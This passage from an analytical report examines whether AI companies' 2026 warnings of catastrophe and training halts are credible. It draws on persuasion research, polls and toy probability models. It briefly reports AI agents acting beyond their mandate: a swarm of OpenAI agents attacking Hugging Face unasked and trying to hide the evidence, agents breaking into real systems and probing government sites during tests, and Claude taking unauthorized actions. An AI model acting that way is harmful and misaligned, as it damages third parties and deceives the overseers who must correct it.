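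Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, developed a theory of this kind of learning. People gradually form beliefs about what persuaders want and how they try to get it, both from experience and from what others tell them. They use these beliefs to judge the persuader as well as the product or claim. When people begin to see an action as a tactic, they interpret it differently and respond to it differently, which Friestad and Wright call the change-of-meaning principle.

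The idea that AI companies' warnings are hype can change how people interpret them. Someone who has never met this idea may take "our product could kill everyone" as an admission, but may take it as a boast after reading Serazio. A stronger warning will not restore the company's credibility, because that person can take it as a stronger boast.

The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarize work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000) in which people were more likely to suspect a motive when it came to mind easily and they had attention to spare. Someone half-listening to the radio may accept a warning they would question in print. Several publications argued in September and October 2026 that doom sells, so that motive should now come to mind more easily, at least for their readers.

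Recognizing a tactic can also increase trust. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that thinking about persuasion could lead consumers to judge a persuader and the offer more favorably when the tactic was credible. Most shoppers know that a money-back guarantee is meant to sell, for example, but they also know that a company with a bad product could not afford to offer one. A warning about AI would gain trust in this way only if people thought a company with a safe product would find it too expensive to issue the same warning.

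### Experiments on disclosed interests

People can find a speaker much less credible when they know about the speaker's financial interest. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) randomly gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study. In one, the lead researcher had no conflicts of interest, and in the other the researcher disclosed several. Clinicians who read about the conflicts rated the study 11 points less credible (plausible range 7 to 15), a drop of 31 percent. Their odds of recommending the drug were about a sixth of the other group's, though that estimate is very imprecise.

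The general public seems to react less. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, ran the same basic experiment with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australian adults. Everyone read 16 news articles of about 50 words. In each, a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had a vested interest. One critic, Professor Dongmei Wang, worked either for a university or a company that made weight-loss pills. The researchers also varied whether the critic was an expert on the subject.

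The students discounted a critic with a vested interest. They rated their belief in the scientist's claim at 6.06 out of 10 when the critic had a vested interest and 5.67 when the critic did not. In the other two groups, the vested interest made no reliable difference to belief in the claim. The third group also rated their trust in the critic, which was lower when the critic had a vested interest (3.96 against 4.95). So these adults held the interest against the critic, but the objection lowered their belief in the claim about as much as one from a critic without a vested interest. Expertise mattered far more to their trust in the critic, which they rated at 5.52 when the critic had relevant expertise and 3.39 when the critic did not.

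Participants also missed some of the conflicts, although each was on the page. When the researchers asked the third group whether the critic had a vested interest, people answered correctly about 12 times out of 16 on average, compared with 8 for guessing. An AI company's interests are much harder to find than the name of an employer. The experiment may understate the effect of a scandal, since participants saw only a few words about each critic and had no reason to care about most of the topics.

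The contrast with the clinicians fits Friestad and Wright's theory. Doctors and nurses have probably heard for years about drug companies' influence on research, so a disclosure reminds them of a tactic they already know. Lacasse and Leo also described several conflicts, while van Antwerpen and colleagues used one short phrase. A loss of trust may not change what people do. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017) reviews earlier experiments in which disclosing industry funding lowered trust in researchers, but notes that patients seemed about as willing to enroll in clinical trials.

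A stake that is personal rather than financial can slightly increase trust. In *When research is me-search* (2021), laypeople trusted a researcher slightly more when the topic affected the researcher personally (4.92 against 4.66), although they did not reliably expect the findings to be more credible. An executive who talks about fearing for their own children may gain a little trust in this way, but listeners who know that the executive owns shares have to weigh that financial stake against the personal one.

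In all of these experiments, readers who noticed a financial interest could easily tell which conclusion it favored. For example, a company that makes weight-loss pills wants people to believe that they work. None of the experiments tested an interest that could favor either conclusion, as an AI company's usually could.

### When the interest could point either way

The arithmetic of candid speakers, promoters and deniers suggests that a listener who can't tell which way a company's interest points is not halfway between trusting a warning and dismissing it. Suppose again that a listener thinks a danger 10 percent likely and gives the company a 30 percent chance of being candid. A company that isn't candid does whatever serves its interest, so it is a promoter if warnings serve that interest and a denier if silence does.

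| Listener's estimate of the chance that warnings pay | Belief in the danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 14% |

A listener who has no idea whether warnings serve the company's interest ends up at 18 percent, close to one who is sure they do. Even a 5 percent suspicion that they do makes the warning much less persuasive. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and allowing for honest mistakes by candid companies would lower the highest figures most.

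Critics of the warnings therefore have an easier task than defenders. Alexander has to convince readers that hype and regulatory capture are both nearly impossible explanations before they will again give a warning the credibility of a statement against interest.

A listener who can imagine a company profiting from either fear or calm can explain away its reassurances as well as its warnings. The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones describes this state of mind in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026). When a new catastrophe arrives, Jones writes, "I have no idea whether it's actually catastrophic" or whether a share sale is coming. Jones takes seriously the possibility that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, but the confusion makes it harder to separate those risks from publicity.

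People in this position may rely on what they already thought of technology companies, or turn to speakers whose interests are easier to identify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, by Alexander's account. His financial interest was clearly in signing. But Serazio also counts the warnings of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions, as part of the industry's sales pitch. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but Anthropic could still benefit if his warning makes its technology sound powerful.

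A company could make it easier for the public to tell where its interest lies. If it supported a rule that bound only itself and its largest rivals, it would weaken the suspicion that it wanted to keep small competitors out. If it published the sales it had lost after a warning, customers and reporters could compare the loss with the money it had raised. Once its shares trade publicly, outsiders can watch whether the price rises or falls when its executives talk about catastrophe, though other news on the same day will often make it unclear whether the talk moved the price.

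## Whether years of company warnings have used up the surprise

The warnings of AI catastrophe in September 2026 drew a bigger public response than earlier ones, although anyone who followed the industry had heard its leaders give such warnings for more than three years. Some had already taken the earlier warnings into account and others had come to suspect the motive behind them, so neither group had much reason to react to another. Either AI companies can still surprise people, or people were responding to something other than the companies.

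### The record

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He pointed back to that post in September 2026, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). These are the main warnings by company leaders since 2023:

- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go badly wrong.
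- January 2026: Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his fear of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and his view that AI companies are themselves a risk. He hoped to "jolt people awake".
- March 2026: Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported bleak warnings about disruption from Altman and from Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir.
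- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that the risks "are clearly here". He asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and added that AI might later threaten humanity itself.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.
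- September 12, 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, and acknowledged in another post that AI could go "very badly".

A listener who knew this record could have predicted that Amodei would call AI dangerous in September, but not that he would ask companies to slow down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, the idea "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. As late as June, he thought AI was best compared to cars, airplanes and drugs. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked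 to.

Amodei's earlier restraint makes his new request for a slowdown more informative. Someone who wanted a slowdown whatever the facts would probably have asked for one in 2023, when the idea was popular among critics of AI. But Anthropic's position had changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is now winning the race, and the leader may lose little from a slowdown that binds everyone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His change of mind could therefore reflect new evidence of danger, the company's new lead, or both.

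Some people were surprised that two rivals agreed. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, thinks OpenAI is in the best position to spread the benefits of AI, and quotes Altman's reply to Amodei. "Dario and Sam don't agree on very much," Reece comments. "This feels big." Because the two were expected to disagree, Altman could cause surprise by repeating what Amodei had just written. A listener who shares Sacks's suspicion of a cartel would draw the opposite conclusion from the same agreement.

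Regular readers can predict more than which side Amodei will take. After he published a sequel to the September essay, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential". Only details, such as the sequel's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, could still surprise a reader like this.

### A researcher who resigned

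Jacob Coxon, a researcher rather than an executive, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. When he resigned in the second week of September, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

People expect employees to defend their employer, or at least to keep quiet. Coxon broke that expectation and gave up his job to do so. He also blamed the companies for the danger he described, so someone could believe everything he wrote and trust Amodei less because of it. A warning from Amodei himself could hardly have that effect unless the listener held it against him.

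Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril"; his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours.

Sharma, an insider at the same company as Coxon, had delivered a similar message only seven months earlier. If the public had simply been waiting to hear from an insider, his resignation should have caused a comparable stir. Lichtenberg looks for the explanation in the audience. Public opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, more than 70 percent of Americans opposed having one nearby, so Coxon's warning reached people who already resented the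 industry.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. Cascades can start by chance and spread both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more credible than Sharma. It also doesn't show how many readers agreed with him, since people look at posts they think are absurd too.

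Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also backed Coxon publicly. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale. If it was a blunder, readers could trust it because he had revealed something his employer would rather have kept quiet, but if it was marketing, they should discount it. His credibility therefore depended partly on whether readers thought Anthropic had approved the post.

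Axios adds that some of the most influential people in AI had shared Hubinger's view for years. Readers who thought the post was a gaffe may not have known that, or may have known it but not expected an employee to be so blunt. Many other Americans barely knew of Anthropic and had probably never come across the earlier warnings.

### What the polls asked

Pollsters found widespread fear of AI in 2026, but their figures depend heavily on the question asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from before the September warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico days after Amodei's essay. Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. The questions below are paraphrases.

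| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 24 to 27 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

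Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73 percent is the sum of the two answers. It does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to threaten human survival, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an event they consider unlikely. The three polls also differ too much in wording to show whether fear rose between June and September.

Two more polls suggest a preference for caution over a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October, 64 percent told the polling center AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). When Public First offered a starker choice, 48 percent thought that AI was good enough already and that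 companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue.

Fear of extinction did not make AI a priority for most voters. Only 6 percent of those in Jain's poll named it as one of their top two issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. An organization launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed, commissioned that poll, so it had little reason to want AI to rank so low.

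#### Trust in the companies' leaders

When Quinnipiac asked adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45 percent said none at all, 29 percent not so much, 21 percent some, and 3 percent a lot. Since 73 percent were worried about human survival and 74 percent distrusted the leaders, at least 47 percent must have done both.

Many people already distrusted AI companies before September. In a poll of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent thought they were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 percent also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Many people evidently believe the companies have both selfish and worthy aims, so they may see a warning as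 partly honest and partly self-serving.

Public First asked people whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Even after months of articles describing warnings of doom as a sales pitch, most respondents did not choose the marketing explanation.

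Someone can think Amodei means what he says and still think he is wrong, so the question does not support Landymore's conclusion that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". The question also has no obvious answer for people who agree with Serazio that a sincere warning can still be a sales pitch.

If about half of adults think AI leaders mean their warnings, as the sincerity question suggests, and 74 percent distrust those leaders, as Quinnipiac found, then roughly a quarter or more must do both. This figure is approximate because it combines separate samples taken about ten days apart. But it suggests that many people distrust AI leaders for some reason other than thinking that they lie about the danger.

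#### Liberals and conservatives

The longest comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

If repeated warnings had lost their effect, the people who had heard the most of them should have reacted least. Liberals' concern rose, even though they probably knew more about the warnings, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because politics changed over the same period. Trump returned to office in 2025, made AI central to his economic plans and dismissed talk of extinction. Conservatives may have followed his lead, and liberals may have grown more suspicious of an industry he favored.

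The size of the political divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" when polled from September 18 to 21. Public First found a smaller gap when it asked about the destruction of humanity, with 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. Since most Trump voters saw such a risk, many of them must disagree with Trump about it.

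American politics cannot fully explain the worry elsewhere. After the same week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that people in Britain were growing more concerned too. But that headline refers to AI's impact in general, which includes jobs as well as human survival.

### Fear of AI without trust in its makers

Nearly half of adults, or more, share a fear with executives they don't trust, and they may believe the warnings because of that distrust. A person who thinks companies hide the dangers of their products has reason to be alarmed when a company admits one. The model of candid speakers and deniers predicts this reaction, and a company could hope for it if its warnings were still surprising. But the CBS poll gives a reason for doubt, because people who think AI companies want power may suspect them of warning in order to get it.

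Many people may have become afraid without paying attention to executives. In Jain's poll, three months before Coxon resigned, more than a quarter of voters already thought extinction likely. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) connects the public's fears to a series of security breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents were involved in that attack and tried to hide the evidence. People could read about it in the news without relying on anyone's prediction.

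The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups, which had long concentrated on elite institutions, were turning to social media creators. In July and August, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, and leaving future catastrophe for last, an order that gives listeners a reason to worry before they have to trust anyone's forecast.

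The Quinnipiac poll gives some support to this explanation. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The swarm in Amodei's September essay is an example of the second, less common worry. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, so the warnings in between do not seem to have changed people's general view of AI much. Opposition to a local data center rose from 65 to 72 percent over the same months. These results don't rule out an effect on fears about survival, because people can consider a technology useful day to day and still think it might eventually lead to disaster.

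Most people also seem unequipped to judge the technical arguments for themselves. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent of 5,154 adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents averaged 48 percent when marking 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users were more confident but scored only 49 percent. People who know this little must rely on someone's word or on events they can understand, and an attack by runaway software is easier to understand than a forecast about self-improving AI.

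A third possibility is that the warnings themselves cause the distrust. Anyone who believes a warning that AI could kill everyone may reasonably ask why the person giving it is building AI. Karpf argues that readers should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Buterin is similarly suspicious of people who expect disaster and keep building. The estimate that about a quarter of adults consider the leaders sincere but don't trust them fits this explanation better than the others. If the explanation is right, another warning from a company that keeps building could make these people more afraid of AI and less willing to rely on the company.

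All three explanations could apply to the same person. Events and other speakers probably account for much of the fear, since it was already widespread before the September warnings. The attack on Hugging Face also gave people something concrete to worry about. The source of the distrust is harder to identify. Some of it may be unrelated to warnings, because people also blame AI companies for data centers, electricity bills and lost jobs.

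### Why polls cannot isolate the speaker

Within about a week, Americans could read warnings from Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman and Musk, along with news of more attacks by AI agents. Everyone who followed the news saw several of these together, and no comparable group heard the same warning from only one of the speakers. Polls taken before and after that week could therefore measure the combined effect of the speakers and events, but not how much each contributed.

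Comparing readers of Amodei's essay with non-readers would not solve the problem. Awareness of Anthropic already varied with education and political party, so the two groups probably differed before anyone read the essay. Asking people what changed their minds would also be unreliable. Someone frightened by the Hugging Face attack might name Amodei because his name was in the headline.

Fear and warnings can also rise together even if neither causes the other. Amodei writes that the Hugging Face attack was one of two things that convinced him to call for a slowdown, and the same attack may have frightened the public directly. People who already feared AI may also have judged Amodei sincere because his warning confirmed what they thought, an effect like the one Collins and colleagues found. In a poll, people who trust his warning would then be more afraid, even though trust had not caused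 their fear.

A poll could show more than these did by asking people which position they had expected the leader of an AI company to take. Without that question, pollsters cannot distinguish listeners who were surprised by a warning from those who had heard similar warnings before and agreed.

### Experiments that vary the message or its source

Researchers can separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of events by giving people the same warning and randomly assigning whose name appears on it. Such experiments on AI risk are hard to find, and the closest ones mostly vary something other than the speaker.

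*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The experiment compared topics but did not compare speakers. It suggests that a company warning of extinction has chosen an unpersuasive topic, whatever people think of the company.

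*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to varying the speaker. AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of fears about AI's goals by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a *WIRED* news story that did not mention existential risk. The texts differed as well as the authors, so if Russell had persuaded more readers than Aschenbrenner, the reason could have been his reputation or his arguments.

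*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, bears on whether warnings lose their force with repetition. It compares people's answers to the same questionnaire before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who responded both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them.

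This fits the idea that experts had already absorbed the arguments and newcomers had not. But attendees had chosen to come and were already much more worried than the general public, and there was no comparison group of people who skipped the event. The survey also measured how much people already knew about the danger, not what they expected a particular speaker to say. An expert who had heard all the arguments might still have reacted to hearing them from Jensen Huang.

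*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that did vary the source. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. It also varied whether the risk was visible or invisible. The experiment measured how credible people found the information and how much they feared AI, and it measured their trust in AI and in science before and after.

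Zhang published the raw data in June, with a description of the design but not of the findings. The data should make it possible to compare how credible people found AI companies and scientists, with about 106 participants for each source. They would be less informative about Anthropic or OpenAI in the United States, because a Chinese participant who reads a warning from "AI companies" can judge only the category, while an American who has followed Amodei since 2023 can also consider his record.

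## What a halt adds to a warning

Anthropic kept building AI throughout its years of warnings, so someone who has followed the company since 2023 may expect another warning but not a halt.

In 2026, people who followed the news had more reasons to expect that AI companies would not halt. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

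The cost of a halt is also easier to see than the cost of a warning, because people know a company can't sell a product it hasn't released.

### How far a halt should move a listener

The model of candid speakers, promoters and deniers can include halts. A listener might think a danger is 10 percent likely, and that the company is 30 percent likely to be candid, 50 percent likely to be a promoter and 20 percent likely to be a denier. A warning alone would raise this listener's estimate of the danger to 15 percent.

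Now suppose that candid companies halt half the time if the danger is real and never if it isn't. Deniers never halt, and promoters halt with probability h whatever the facts. For a warning and a halt together:

likelihood ratio = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5h) ÷ 0.5h = 1 + 0.3 ÷ h

| How often promoters halt (h) | Chance of a halt once the company has warned | Likelihood ratio of warning and halt | Belief in the danger afterwards | Belief that the company is candid afterwards |
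|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 60% |
| 10% | 12% | 4 | 31% | 23% |
| 30% | 31% | 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 6% |

If promoters almost never halt, a halt makes a nearly worthless warning persuasive and raises the listener's trust in the company to twice its original level. If promoters benefit enough from halting to do it 30 percent of the time, a halt adds only 3 points to the trust the warning had already produced. At 50 percent, a halt adds nothing, because promoters halt as often as candid companies facing a real danger.

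These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the highest is again the most sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If candid companies mistakenly halted in one safe case out of 50, the 64 percent would fall to 53 percent.

Listeners also learn something when a company warns and carries on. With h at 2 percent, their belief in the danger should fall from 15 percent to 13 percent. The drop is small because, in the model, even candid companies carry on half the time. People who think an honest company would always stop should lower their belief more.

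A halt can be good evidence even when it serves the company. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that OpenAI slowed down that August because a company with unreliable products would not last long: "Safety is the product." If so, OpenAI deserves little credit for selflessness. But a restaurant that closes its kitchen because of rats is also protecting its business, and its customers still learn about the rats. Likewise, a halt is good evidence of a safety problem if the company would not have halted without one.

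### Other reasons to halt

A company might halt for at least five reasons unrelated to danger, and outsiders would need different information to rule out each one.

| Explanation | Public information that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The new system disappointed its makers | Outside test results from before the halt, showing that it clearly beat the previous model |
| The company was short of money or computing power | Accounts showing enough cash, and records showing that the chips set aside for the halted work stood idle or ran safety tests |
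| A government or court was about to force a halt | Dated records showing that the company decided before officials raised the matter |
| The company wanted publicity | A halt that the company kept quiet, or one that cost more in lost sales than the attention could be worth |
| The company wanted rules that would bind competitors | A halt that continued after the proposed rules had failed |

Suppose each of these reasons would lead a promoter to halt 2 percent of the time, so that h is about 10 percent. A warning and a halt then bring the listener's belief to 31 percent. If the company publishes enough to rule out two of the reasons, belief rises to 40 percent, and if it rules out four, belief rises to 64 percent. The last reasons ruled out raise belief the most, so a company that addresses only the easiest ones should not expect to be believed much more.

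People offered most of these explanations when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had suspended some training. Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some commenters called the halt fashionable marketing. One wondered whether laboratories would start to use safety as an excuse when training runs went badly. Liu agrees that outsiders can hardly tell whether safety is the real reason, and notes that OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its revenue had grown 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning far more.

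In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion, one participant suggested that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing its investors. Others replied that a halt in August could not explain earlier poor results, and that revenue depends on the models a company has already released. These are good objections to the claim that the halt was an excuse for past results, but weaker ones to the idea that OpenAI wanted investors to expect less in future.

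Legal pressure is hard to rule out as a reason for OpenAI's August delay. Lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI had also postponed an earlier model, GPT-5.6, after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. That is evidence against a direct order, but OpenAI could still have acted voluntarily to head off a law.

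The commercial newsletter article *OpenAI Paused a Model. What It Actually Built Was a Moat* suggested that safety reviews were becoming a barrier to new competitors. OpenAI did want common rules, but Altman wrote that it would "act unilaterally in the meantime". When a company halts before its rivals have to, that is some evidence that it isn't trying to burden them, though a short halt lets it make the case for rules while giving up little.

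A sixth motive may have been to keep staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left without a halt. This motive is selfish, but if the researchers threatened to leave because of what they had seen in the models, their threat is a sign of danger.

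### GPT-2, face recognition and Claude Mythos

OpenAI's first well-known halt came in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

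Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. News stories described the program as too dangerous to release, and researchers without access to the full model could not check whether that was true. That August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding the model, since it sold no products at the time.

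Close readers had some reason to expect OpenAI's refusal to publish, because its 2018 charter said that safety concerns would probably reduce how much research it published. The refusal surprised people who knew only the company's name. That surprise brought more attention than trust, and when the affair ended quietly, skeptics had an example of a false alarm. The alarm may not have been false, since OpenAI had warned of gradual misuse and the delay gave others time to prepare, but outsiders could not tell whether a danger had been avoided or had never existed.

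Three larger companies restricted their sales of face-recognition software in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law.

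Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, argued that lawmakers could no longer deny the threat when even the makers of the technology refused to sell it. His argument matches Kelley's description of augmentation almost exactly. But Cagle's organization had campaigned against police use of the software for years, so he was urging others to draw this inference and did not need persuading himself.

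The three companies gave up different amounts of business. CNBC reported that face recognition had not earned IBM significant revenue. Microsoft said that it was not selling the software to American police departments, but Amazon had police customers. All three acted within four days, under intense public pressure, and Amazon and Microsoft called for national rules. An observer could therefore explain their decisions without assuming that they had learned anything new about the danger.

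The public already had better evidence than the halts. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that IBM's software misjudged the sex of about a third of darker-skinned women, compared with fewer than one in 100 lighter-skinned men. Anyone could repeat such a test on a product already for sale. Few people can test an unreleased AI model, so the public depends more on what its maker does.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to GPT-2's. The company said it would not release the model publicly because of its hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organizations. In June it released a safer version to a wider public, and its product chief told Axios the company was "deliberately more conservative" about that release. Development continued, and by early August the British government's AI Security Institute had tested a later model, Claude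 Mythos 5.

Anthropic probably gave up more with this halt than OpenAI had with GPT-2, because Anthropic had paying customers who would have wanted the model. The halt also made the model famous. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* calls it "much-feared", and Semafor reports that its capabilities prompted regulatory scrutiny. In September, OpenAI also launched its own powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of businesses first. Both companies said they were giving organizations time to fix their software before attackers got the same tools. That is a sensible precaution if the models are as capable as the companies say, though a skeptic could say that OpenAI had copied a successful advertisement.

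A restricted release lets some outside organizations test whether the model does what its maker fears, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate. A complete halt lacks this advantage as evidence if the company stops work before a model exists, because outsiders then have nothing to test.

### The first halts in development

GPT-2 and Mythos were finished models, and the face-recognition companies withdrew existing products. No company in these cases halted the development of a more powerful AI system. Companies have since halted such development, but only partly and for short periods.

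The halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. They followed incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

- On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that it was slowing the development of Astra because it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- On August 18, it disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
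- On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of the work had already resumed.
- On September 25, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that it was the second halt in three months. OpenAI announced the end of this halt on October 23, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

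These events meet the definition of a halt, but they fall well short of what campaigners for a pause want. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point but still counts the events as "substantial pausing". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says more bluntly of both companies that "neither is stopping".

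#### Who was surprised

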